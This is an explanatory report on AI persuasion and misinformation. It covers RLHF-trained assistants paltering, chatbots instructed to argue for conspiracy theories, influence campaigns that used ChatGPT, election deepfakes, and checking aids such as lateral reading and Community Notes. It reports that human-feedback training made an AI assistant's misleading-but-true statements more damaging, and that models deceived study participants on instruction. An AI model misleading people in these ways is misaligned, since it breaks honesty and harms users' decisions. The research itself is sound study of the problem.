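Training can make paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, more harmful. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined an AI assistant in a marketplace, where misleading advice led users to make worse decisions. Paltering and unsupported claims did about equal damage before the assistant was trained on human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people rate highly. After this training, the damage from paltering nearly doubled, making it the most harmful of the four misleading tactics studied.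 This may be because raters can mark down a statement they recognise as false, but can't easily see what a true statement leaves out.

When AI systems are free to lie, paltering (misleading people with true statements) is probably not yet the main way they mislead people. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, persuaders almost never used misleading statements without also making false ones. Paltering could become more common if developers train models to avoid false statements but not misleading ones.

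Listeners can discount selected facts if they know someone selected them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive when people learned it was trying to persuade them. But a chatbot arguing for a true conclusion would have to make the same disclosure, so disclosure may make people more cautious without making them better at telling which conclusions are true.

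### Where the truth does have an advantage

Costello and colleagues found three differences that favour the truth, even though the average changes in belief were about equal.

The first difference is that the AI without safeguards produced more large changes in belief when it argued against a theory, with 16% of participants moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Arguing for a theory, it persuaded many people that there might be something to it. Arguing against one, it persuaded a smaller number to give it up almost entirely. Perhaps this is because a single fact can be enough to disprove a theory but not to prove one. If only large changes affect what people do, the truth has more of an advantage than the averages suggest.

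The second is that corrections worked. After the AI had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and an AI rebutted its false claims in another conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% confident about chemicals from aircraft ended at 10%. In the fourth experiment, corrections again reversed the effect of arguing for a theory but not the effect of arguing against one, since a case that rests on true claims can survive having its errors pointed out.

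These were nearly ideal conditions for a correction. It came immediately, addressed the exact claims each person had heard, and included an admission that the AI had been deceptive. Someone who reads a false argument online will rarely get any of this.

The third difference is in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. Gemini made no detectable difference.

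Some of the gap in the overall results comes from GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory whatever its instructions were. But even when the AI followed its instructions, arguing against a theory changed people's posts about three times as much as arguing for it. The gap remained even among people whose private belief had not moved towards the AI's position. Costello and colleagues think that people are more careful about what they share because being wrong in public can damage their reputation.

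This is more encouraging than the study in which American partisans were as likely to share false political stories as true ones. The results may differ because those partisans were choosing whether to pass on someone else's headline, while these participants had to put a claim in their own words just after discussing the evidence. But nobody published anything, and people who say they would keep quiet about a theory may still repeat it to friends.

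Across the four experiments, participants who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in whichever direction the AI argued, so their trust did not help them separate truth from falsehood. Frequent AI users changed their beliefs less. Political views and age made no reliable difference, and education made only a small one.

For someone who knows little about a subject, a convincing argument from an AI is weak evidence that its conclusion is true. It is stronger evidence if the developer has made the AI reluctant to argue for falsehoods, but a listener usually can't tell this from the argument. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both argued fluently against conspiracy theories, and the difference between them became clear only when they were told to argue for the theories.

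## Does persuasive AI content spread and change what people believe?

In the experiments on AI persuasion, researchers made sure that every participant saw the AI's arguments. Outside the laboratory, most people never come across a given argument, and many who do scroll past it. The experiments therefore measure an argument's effect on people who pay attention to it, which is usually much larger than its average effect across a whole country.

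### From an experiment to a population

A rough estimate of the effect on a population multiplies four numbers:

average change = share exposed × share of those who engage × average shift × share of the shift that lasts

All the numbers in this table are invented. Shifts are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Situation | Exposed | Engage | Average shift | Lasts | Average change across everyone |
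|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An experiment, measured straight away | 100% | 100% | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| A campaign that has to attract people to its own chatbot | 2% | 25% | 10 | 40% | 0.02 |
| The same campaign with arguments twice as persuasive | 2% | 25% | 20 | 40% | 0.04 |
| The original arguments in a chatbot that half the population already uses | 50% | 20% | 10 | 40% | 0.4 |

Doubling the persuasiveness adds only 0.02 points, while putting the same arguments where people already are multiplies the effect by 20. A small average can also include a larger change in a few people. In the second row, 995 of every 1,000 people don't change at all, and the other five change by an average of 4 points.

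The formula is crude. People who seek out a false story often believe it already, so reading it can change their beliefs less than it would change those of a typical participant in an experiment. Opposing campaigns may also cancel each other out. But the formula leaves out people who never saw the story and heard it from a friend who did.

Professionally made video advertisements on policy issues typically move viewers' opinions by about 4.5 points, according to an article reposted on the website Brewminate. But *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a review of 40 field experiments in which campaigning had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. It also describes a campaign that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

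That is about three advertisements a day, so the campaign can't have failed for lack of exposure. Viewers may have ignored the advertisements or soon forgotten them. Votes are also harder to change than opinions on a single policy, so the difference between watching in a laboratory and watching at home doesn't explain the whole gap.

AI makes persuasive arguments cheap to produce, but putting them in front of people still costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that persuading one voter with an LLM costs $48 to $74, including the cost of exposure, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign but much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing. The paper concludes that chatbots probably did not pose a substantial threat to democracies at the time, but might if reaching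 people with them became easier.

### The dispute over scale

Many people expect persuasive AI content to mislead the public on a large scale. In a survey that Simon and Altay cite, 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. The reasoning is that AI lets anyone flood the internet with falsehoods, make each one more convincing, and tailor it to its reader.

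Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded* that all three fears are overblown. People could already find more misinformation than they wanted, and most of it went unnoticed, so they say more supply won't increase demand or give people more time to read. A small group of very active users consumes most misinformation, and they differ from other users in their strong partisanship or distrust of institutions, not in having better access.

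On quality, they reply that most people get their news from a handful of well-known outlets, so they would never see the improved falsehoods, and that reliable outlets can use AI too. They calculate that, because false content is so rare, AI would have to increase the appeal of false content 20 to 100 times more than it increases the appeal of reliable content to give false content the advantage.

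"Tipping the scales" is a demanding standard, however. If 5% of the news people read is false and AI doubles the amount of false news they read, the false share rises to about 9.5%, and most of the news they read is still true. The three researchers also warn that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be larger elsewhere.

Repetition may also change what people believe, since they tend to believe claims they have met before. Simon and Altay doubt that this effect carries over well from the laboratory. They cite research in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements increased belief among Republicans but decreased it among Democrats, and other work in which the effect disappeared when people distrusted the source. But in the product experiments described earlier, labelling a claim as advertising did not significantly change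 the effect of repetition, so distrust may not always protect people.

### More AI text, mostly where few people look

The volume of AI content has grown, as predicted. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The table adds older figures from other research, cited in that paper or in *Machines in the Crowd* (2025).

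| Where | Share with AI-generated text | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All web pages in the study | 24% | August 2026 |
| Pages on the most central sites | 11.6% | August 2026 |
| Pages on the least central sites | 27.5% | August 2026 |
| American newspaper articles | about 9% | Summer 2025 |
| New English Wikipedia articles | over 5% | 2025 or earlier |
| Reddit posts | about 2.5% | January 2022 to July 2024 |

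(The Reddit figure covers almost a year before ChatGPT existed, which pulls it down.)

A site is central if many other well-linked sites link to it. The most central include the Internet Archive and the Financial Times, while the least central are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. The two least central of the study's six tiers account for 79% of the growth in AI text. Links don't measure visits, but if people mostly read well-linked sites, AI text makes up a smaller share of what they read than of what is online. That would fit the sceptics' argument about attention.

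Most of this text probably isn't misinformation either. The study's examples of sites in the lowest tiers include a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder. A business that uses a chatbot to edit its opening hours adds to the 24% without misleading anyone.

Among false posts, AI-made ones spread unusually well. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) counted a misinformation post as viral if it ranked in the top 1% for its month by reposts, likes and replies. The share of AI-generated images was 1.56 times as high among viral misleading image posts as among all misleading image posts. For example, if AI images were 10% of the misleading images, they would be about 16% of the viral ones. The ratio was 1.25 for AI-generated videos and slightly below 1 for real pictures with false captions.

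This is evidence against the view that fabricated content goes unread. It doesn't show that people believed the posts, because a reply saying "this is fake" adds as much to a post's virality as a reply from someone who believes it. AI images may also spread because they are striking or funny in ways that miscaptioned photographs aren't.

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) collected 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026. Most impersonated a person or group, or were fabricated outright. Together they received tens of millions of views, on the order of one per UK resident over 15 months. Some people will have seen several items and many none. Some viewers may have lived abroad, and the researchers surely missed other items. Still, a few successful fakes can reach a large audience even if the typical fake reaches almost nobody.

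### Two campaigns with mixed results

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign that used ChatGPT. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, its first high-impact ratings.

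The Russian operatives mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a supposed research centre under an invented leader, Mia Clark, and hired local staff who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. They also made fake recordings. In one, during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this.

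The operatives' widest-reaching trick did not need persuasive AI. They said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. At least one such event took place. After a Polish outlet reported it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

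AI-made fakes were a minority of the Russian operatives' work. The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and some of those reports took credit for events the operatives had nothing to do with. People who run influence campaigns have a motive to exaggerate their success, so the denials and news stories are better evidence than their own accounts.

The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and pitched articles under their names about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, and one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators also generated social media comments in English and Persian, but these drew few likes, views or replies.

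The same people used the same AI to write the articles and the comments, and the articles spread further because they reached the audiences of existing publications. The failure of the comments supports what Ben Nimmo of OpenAI had told Michigan Public (2024), that AI helps propagandists produce more content but doesn't solve their main problem, which is distribution.

The articles complicate his point, because AI helped with distribution too. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that ChatGPT made the writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have struggled with this a few years ago. One of the invented journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, had a column in a small Florida newspaper, according to Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*. Simon, Altay and Mercier rely on trusted outlets to limit how much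 misinformation people see, and that works only as long as the outlets' editors can spot it. (Some of the outlets did less editing than others. Hoskins also posted on the American site Daily Kos, in a section that anyone can join and that staff don't review beforehand.)

However, content can reach many people without changing what they believe. A government may deny a rumour because many people believe it or because it fears that they soon will, and the denial tells some people about the rumour for the first time. An outlet with 2 million followers may have had only a few hundred readers for a given article, and Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments. OpenAI caught both campaigns, so they can't show how well undetected campaigns do.

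### Elections

AI did not upend the 2024 elections, despite predictions that it would. There were incidents, such as automated calls imitating President Biden's voice that reached up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters. But the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Simon and Altay think politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that 2024 brought no catastrophe but warn against mistaking that for stability.

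AI was far more common in campaigns by the American midterms of November 2026. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The project thinks its count is almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes attack advertisements involving defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

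Campaigns pay to show these advertisements, so they don't have the trouble reaching people that the Iranian comments had, but advertising changes few votes. Vivid fake scenes might work better than ordinary attacks, but spending on such scenes isn't evidence that they do, since campaigns also spend heavily on advertisements that don't work. An AI-generated advertisement also isn't necessarily misleading.

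### When people go to the AI themselves

The sceptics' case is weakest for conversations, where chatbots have proved very persuasive even without personalisation. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes one set of experiments in which a chatbot arguing for the candidate a participant liked less moved opinion by roughly 10 points. Altay, one of the sceptics, told New Scientist, in remarks carried by Brewminate, that the effects in these studies are "much bigger" than those of classic campaigns and closer to what experts achieve in person. In 2023 he, Simon and Mercier wrote that nobody had shown AI could make content more persuasive by personalising it. They were right to doubt personalisation, which added less than half a point in the largest study.

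People also come to chatbots with questions, so a chatbot's answers already have an audience. The last row of the table of invented numbers illustrates this case, where a modest shift adds up. The 2023 paper set aside chatbots' accidental errors because it identified no clear route by which they would spread and become a serious risk to society.

So far the evidence mostly supports them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that chatbots' answers are sometimes wrong but sees little sign that relying on chatbots for political information will make people much less informed. In tests that the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, ran between February and August 2026, popular chatbots consistently pushed back against false claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

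These are among the best-known election falsehoods, so developers know to prepare chatbots for them. The tests are weaker evidence of how chatbots answer questions about a local candidate's record, where a wrong answer might go unnoticed. AISI's reassuring findings also apply only to chatbots that nobody has set up to mislead. If a company or government slanted a popular chatbot, it would not need to find an audience, which is the obstacle that has limited propagandists so far.

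### Doubting what is true

People who learn that anything can be faked may stop believing things that are real. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts worried about this before the midterms, as well as about voters falling for fakes. In signal detection terms, general suspicion raises the threshold for believing something without improving the ability to tell real from fake.

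*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. Participants read a misleading article written by AI, and it influenced their reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. Some had received a warning beforehand about AI as a source. The warning lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

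The earlier news feed experiments suggest the same thing, since people misjudged more of the true headlines when most headlines were false. People who believe fakes are everywhere might react similarly even if fakes are rare, but this is only a guess, because nobody told the participants in those experiments what to expect.

How much harm this does depends on how common misinformation is. Suppose, as estimated earlier, that about 5% of online news is misinformation, and that people accept 60% of true news and 30% of false news. Suppose also that talk of deepfakes makes them 10 percentage points less likely to accept any story, true or false.

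| Out of 100 news items | True items accepted (of 95) | False items accepted (of 5) | Accepted items that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 57 | 1.5 | 97.4% |
| After | 47.5 | 1.0 | 97.9% |

They give up 9.5 true beliefs to avoid 0.5 false ones, and what they still believe is hardly more accurate than before. Even if a fifth of all news were false, they would lose four true beliefs for every false one they avoided. This could still be worthwhile when a false belief is much more dangerous than a missed truth, as with a fake cure. But in most headline experiments, people already lean slightly towards doubting true news, and warnings about AI make many of them doubt it more.

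### Dismissing real evidence as fake

The guilty can exploit the same doubt by claiming that a genuine recording is AI-made. Researchers call the benefit they gain the liar's dividend. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite limited evidence that this tactic can work for politicians, but they don't think it depends on AI. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before generative AI was widely available. They think the success of such denials depends mainly on partisanship and how much people already trust the person making them.

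But the technology does affect how much a recording should count. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that when a politician takes a bribe, a recording of it comes out half the time. When convincing forgeries are hard to make, a fake recording of an innocent politician comes out once in 1,000 cases. The likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 0.1%, or 500. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the politician was guilty should be about 98% sure after hearing the recording.

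If forgery becomes so easy that a fake appears in 5% of innocent cases, the ratio falls to 10, and the same listener should be only about 53% sure. A guilty politician therefore benefits from fakes of other politicians. The denial itself is almost no evidence either way, because innocent and guilty politicians would both call the recording fake.

Some of the new doubt is therefore reasonable. It is unwarranted when people overestimate how common forgeries are, or when they apply the lower ratio to recordings supported by other evidence, such as a witness who was there. Asking a chatbot may not settle whether a recording is real, because most chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the content themselves.

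## What helps people check a claim for themselves?

General warnings about fakes make people doubt true stories as well as false ones. To show that a checking aid works better than these warnings, researchers have to test it on both true and false stories.

### Searching online

Social media companies, civil society groups and government agencies all advise people to look up a suspicious story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments with Americans (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023). Participants judged whether popular articles were true, usually within three days of publication, and professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. In Experiments 1 and 5, one group searched online before judging and another did not. In the other three, participants judged each article before and after searching.

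The table shows how searching changed the share of articles that people called true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | False articles | True articles | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: new articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2: new articles, same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3: articles 3 to 6 months old, same people | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4: articles about COVID-19, same people | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
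| 5: new articles, separate groups | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

Searching increased belief in false articles every time. There is no consistent sign that it improved discernment, though the last column is a rough subtraction and the effects on true articles in Experiments 2 and 4 could be due to chance. People became more willing to believe whatever they had looked up. In Experiment 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a false article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to false.

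Aslett and colleagues suspect data voids, which are search terms for which few reliable pages exist, so that unreliable pages fill the results. In Experiment 5, a browser extension recorded what Google returned. Of the people who looked up a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% of those who looked up a true one. Searching raised belief in false articles among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites. Among people who saw only very reliable sites it made no difference, so even good results did not lower belief in a false article. (People influence their own results by what they type, so this comparison can't prove that bad results caused the belief.)

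Search results depended heavily on the wording of the search. About 9% of searches repeated the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included both words, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered".

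Whoever coins a phrase can therefore influence what a sceptical reader finds. Low-quality outlets also reuse one another's stories, and a reader may mistake the copies for independent confirmation. The last of these experiments took place in 2021, when people still had to write the copies themselves, but an LLM can now produce them in minutes.

In Experiment 1, searching raised belief in true stories from low-quality outlets by 10.5 points, presumably because readers found the same news elsewhere. The increase for true stories from mainstream outlets was 4.5 points.

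*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 765 searches about misleading articles from Experiment 5. People who rejected the article had searched slightly more often (1.8 times against 1.5) and used fewer of the headline's words in their searches. This doesn't count as a replication because the participants were the same. In a new user study, the researchers tried to steer people towards better searches through the design of the search page. This had little effect, though people who read the whole list of results seemed to write better searches afterwards.

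AI systems can also do the searching. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compared a chatbot, a set of links and a fixed text with a control group in three countries. Only the chatbot measurably raised discernment, and the gain was tiny (d = 0.097). At that size, a randomly chosen chatbot user would judge better than someone from the control group about 53 times in 100. All three aids made people less willing to share false claims, but this shows better judgement only if they stayed as willing to share true ones.

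People may stop benefiting once the help ends. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people spent a month discussing real and AI-generated news items with a chatbot that could search the web. The conversations reduced their belief in misinformation but did not lastingly improve their ability to judge news. Many search engines now put an AI summary above the results, and *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that these summaries affect what people think. Someone who reads only the summary depends on its accuracy.

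### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers also search, but often to find out who is behind a website. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford students evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study it, and official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers left after a quick look and searched for this information in new tabs, a method Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better conclusions in much less time.

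Someone who lands on an unfamiliar page starts by noting only who published it. They then search for that name in a new tab and scan the results before clicking any. Next, they look at what other sources say about who runs the site, who pays for it and how accurate it has been. They wait until then to decide whether to go back to the page or find a better account of the same claim.

Wineburg's group later tested six 50-minute lessons in government classes across an American school district. The 271 students who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than the 228 students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning students at random, so differences between teachers may explain some of the gain.

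Lateral reading should avoid many data voids, because the reader searches for the publisher's name rather than wording the publisher used. This is an inference, since Aslett and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of search.

Lateral readers judge the source of a claim, so the method works best when the source has a track record. A week-old website has no reputation to check, whether or not it is honest. Lateral readers may also reject true stories from low-quality outlets, the kind of stories that ordinary searching helped people believe.

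### Training people to recognise persuasion

Some claims are so new that people can find nothing online about them or their sources. Psychologists have therefore tried teaching people about common misinformation techniques, such as appeals to fear, so that they can recognise them in claims nobody has checked. This training is called inoculation, or prebunking.

Critics suspect that inoculation against misinformation mostly makes people more suspicious. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with inoculation games and found that players became more sceptical without getting better at telling true news from false. In a 2024 trial by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, training against emotional manipulation helped only when combined with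 a reminder to think about accuracy. A 2026 meta-analysis, however, found gains in discernment.

Guo and colleagues based their own training on 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, in 51 languages. An LLM listed the persuasive tactics in each claim, and two researchers sorted these into 48 strategies in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion were the most common, each appearing in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fear and invented information.

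A persuasion strategy can be common in false claims without being a sign of falsehood. Only 4% of the claims in the collection were rated true, so the collection is weak evidence of how often true claims use the same strategies. If 65% of true claims appeal to authority, the same share as for false claims, the likelihood ratio is 1, and an appeal to authority doesn't help people tell true claims from false ones. The full briefing allowed for this with a reminder that using a persuasion strategy doesn't make a claim false.

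In July 2026, the researchers tested the briefing on 749 American adults. Each person received one of five briefings at random, then rated the believability of 20 claims about recent events on a scale of 1 to 7. Seven of the claims were true, and an LLM had written the 13 false ones.

| Briefing given to people | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 |
| Reminder only | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 |
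| Prompt to consider accuracy | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| Strategies | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 |
| Strategies and reminder | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 |

None of the briefings lowered human readers' average belief in true claims, so this training did not produce the cynicism that critics found in earlier work. But the full briefing widened the gap by only 0.23 points, which could be due to chance (uncertainty range −0.12 to 0.58).

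The result was more promising for claims on topics that participants said they hardly knew, where the full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points (range 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 for familiar topics. Unfamiliar topics matter most for unverified claims, and Guo and colleagues had planned to test whether familiarity made a difference. But participants rated their familiarity after the briefing, which might have influenced their ratings. About 15% of people dropped out of the two groups that learned the strategies, compared with 8% of the others, so the people who stayed may have been more patient. Nobody measured whether the effect lasted beyond the session. Even after the full briefing, participants named one of the strategies in only 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, up from 1.3% without a briefing.

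Guo and colleagues also ran the experiment on simulated readers, LLMs told to answer as particular American adults. With GPT-4o-mini, the full briefing raised the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered that of false claims from 3.25 to 2.63. The gap between true and false claims grew by 1.29 points, more than five times as much as in people, so testing only simulated readers would have badly overestimated the briefing's effect on people.

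In one simulation, Gemini 2.5 Flash became more suspicious and less discerning, as the critics fear, when it learned the strategies without the reminder. Its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its ratings of false claims it knew nothing about stayed at 4.38. Propagandists could also use the list of strategies, since in another simulation, false claims that an LLM wrote using it seemed slightly more believable to simulated readers.

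Correcting a specific claim may work better than giving a general warning. In *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*, debunking a misleading article significantly reduced its influence, while an advance warning about AI did not. But someone has to check a claim before it can be debunked, and professional fact-checkers can check only a small share of what people read.

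### Why a crowd can judge better than its members

Ordinary people might judge a claim more accurately as a group than individually. Suppose each person is right 68% of the time, the average in the American headline experiments, and nobody influences anyone else. The majority of a group of three is right if all three people are right (0.68³ = 31.4%) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.68² × 0.32 = 44.4%), so the majority is right 75.8% of the time. Larger groups do better because mistakes that people make separately tend to cancel out.

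| Number of people | Majority right, if each is right 68% of the time | Majority right, if each is right 54% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 54% |
| 11 | 90% | 61% |
| 25 | 97% | 66% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 79% |

The last column uses the accuracy of people judging whether strangers are lying. People have only a slight ability to do this, but combining the judgments of a large enough crowd would still improve accuracy.

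The calculation fails if people make the same mistakes. Suppose one claim in five is misleading, and 75% of people judge an ordinary claim correctly but only 40% judge a misleading one correctly. The average person is right 68% of the time. A majority vote of 101 people would get nearly all the ordinary claims right but only about 2% of the misleading ones, or about 80% overall. Adding another thousand people wouldn't help, because most of them would misjudge the same claims.

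People in a crowd often make the same mistakes. A large crowd would probably have believed most of the false statements in the wombat experiment. Repeating a false claim can make a whole audience more likely to believe it. If everyone in a crowd asks the same chatbot, they will all pick up its errors.

Comparisons of crowds with professional fact-checkers have given mixed results. In 2021 Jennifer Allen and colleagues had 1,128 Americans rate 207 articles from the headline and opening lines, while three fact-checkers researched each article. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. William Godel and colleagues used 135 popular stories less than three days old. Their crowds did not match the professionals, and did best when the researchers counted only people who knew a lot about politics.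 Crowds, like individuals, may find new stories harder to judge.

### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, runs the best-studied system of this kind. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) explains that X shows a note to everyone only if people with different perspectives rate it well, so a majority of good ratings isn't enough. An algorithm infers people's perspectives from how they have rated other notes.

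This rule helps when people on the left and right make different mistakes, because agreement between them is then better evidence than agreement among people on one side. It doesn't guard against mistakes that both sides make, such as those that come from knowing no battery chemistry.

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on Community Notes. Contributors' verdicts often agree with those of professional fact-checkers, but they aren't independent of them, since about one note in twenty cites a fact-checking source. Work by Thomas Renault and colleagues suggests that a note cuts reposts by nearly half once it appears. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) also found that notes reduce the spread of false posts.

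Yet *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the system reduced engagement with misleading posts overall. Both findings can be right, because notes in Renault's data took 15 hours on average to appear, and by then a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. Halving the reposts from the remaining 20% would reduce the post's total reposts by about 10%. If one misleading post in ten gets a note, total reposts of misleading posts would fall by about 1%, which would be very hard to detect.

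Other estimates of the delay are longer. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, who analysed 1.8 million notes, put the average at 65.7 hours after the original post. ISD, a research organisation that studies online extremism and disinformation, reports a median of more than 15 hours. The average can be much higher than the median because a few notes arrive very late. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone writes a note and another 7.2 hours before the note receives a verdict, so writing notes faster would shorten only part of the delay.

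Most notes are never published. Only 11.5% of those that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues studied won enough agreement to appear, and *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a similar 10.1% for notes on health. ISD looked at popular false claims about two hurricanes in 2024, when people urgently needed accurate information. One in ten of these claims received a visible note, after 46 hours on average.

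Political claims are especially difficult for Community Notes, because the people who must agree on a note are least likely to agree about politics. Before the American midterms of November 2026, X failed to flag 93.1% of the false election claims that the monitoring company NewsGuard identified, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Four of the false claims came from X's owner, Elon Musk, and none of those four carried a note.

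Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with a similar system in 2025. Mündges (2026) reports in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that by September 2026 the system had more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, or about one note for every 28 contributors. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) examined posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replies that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old programme. Both can be true, because volunteers choose different posts from professionals.

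Volunteers' notes also don't always check facts. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the midterms. About a quarter concerned politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta used to exempt from fact-checking, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context.

Corrections don't seem to make people who post misleading claims more careful, either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared about 29,000 misleading posts that carried a visible note with a similar number whose notes never appeared. People who were publicly corrected went on to post misleading content about as often as those whose posts never showed a note.

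The system also does little to help people believe true news, where Pfänder and Altay see more room for improvement. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), X does not display notes that confirm a post's accuracy, so readers can only take reassurance from the absence of a note. This offers little reassurance if notes appear on one false post in ten and never on a true one, because a true post is then only about 1.1 times as likely as a false one to have no note (100/90).

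## Can machines do the checking?

On X, users can ask Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, about a post instead of waiting for a Community Note from volunteers. *Fact-check?* looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Half of Grok's answers arrived within 59 seconds. Only 968 of the posts displayed a Community Note, and these notes typically appeared about seven hours after the first question to Grok.

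Machines can check several different things, and a good result on one is easy to mistake for a good result on another.

| Tool | What a positive result shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI fact-checker | The evidence it found supports the claim | The evidence may be false, incomplete or misread |
| Provenance record or watermark | The file came from a certain camera, program or AI model | Everything the file says or shows |
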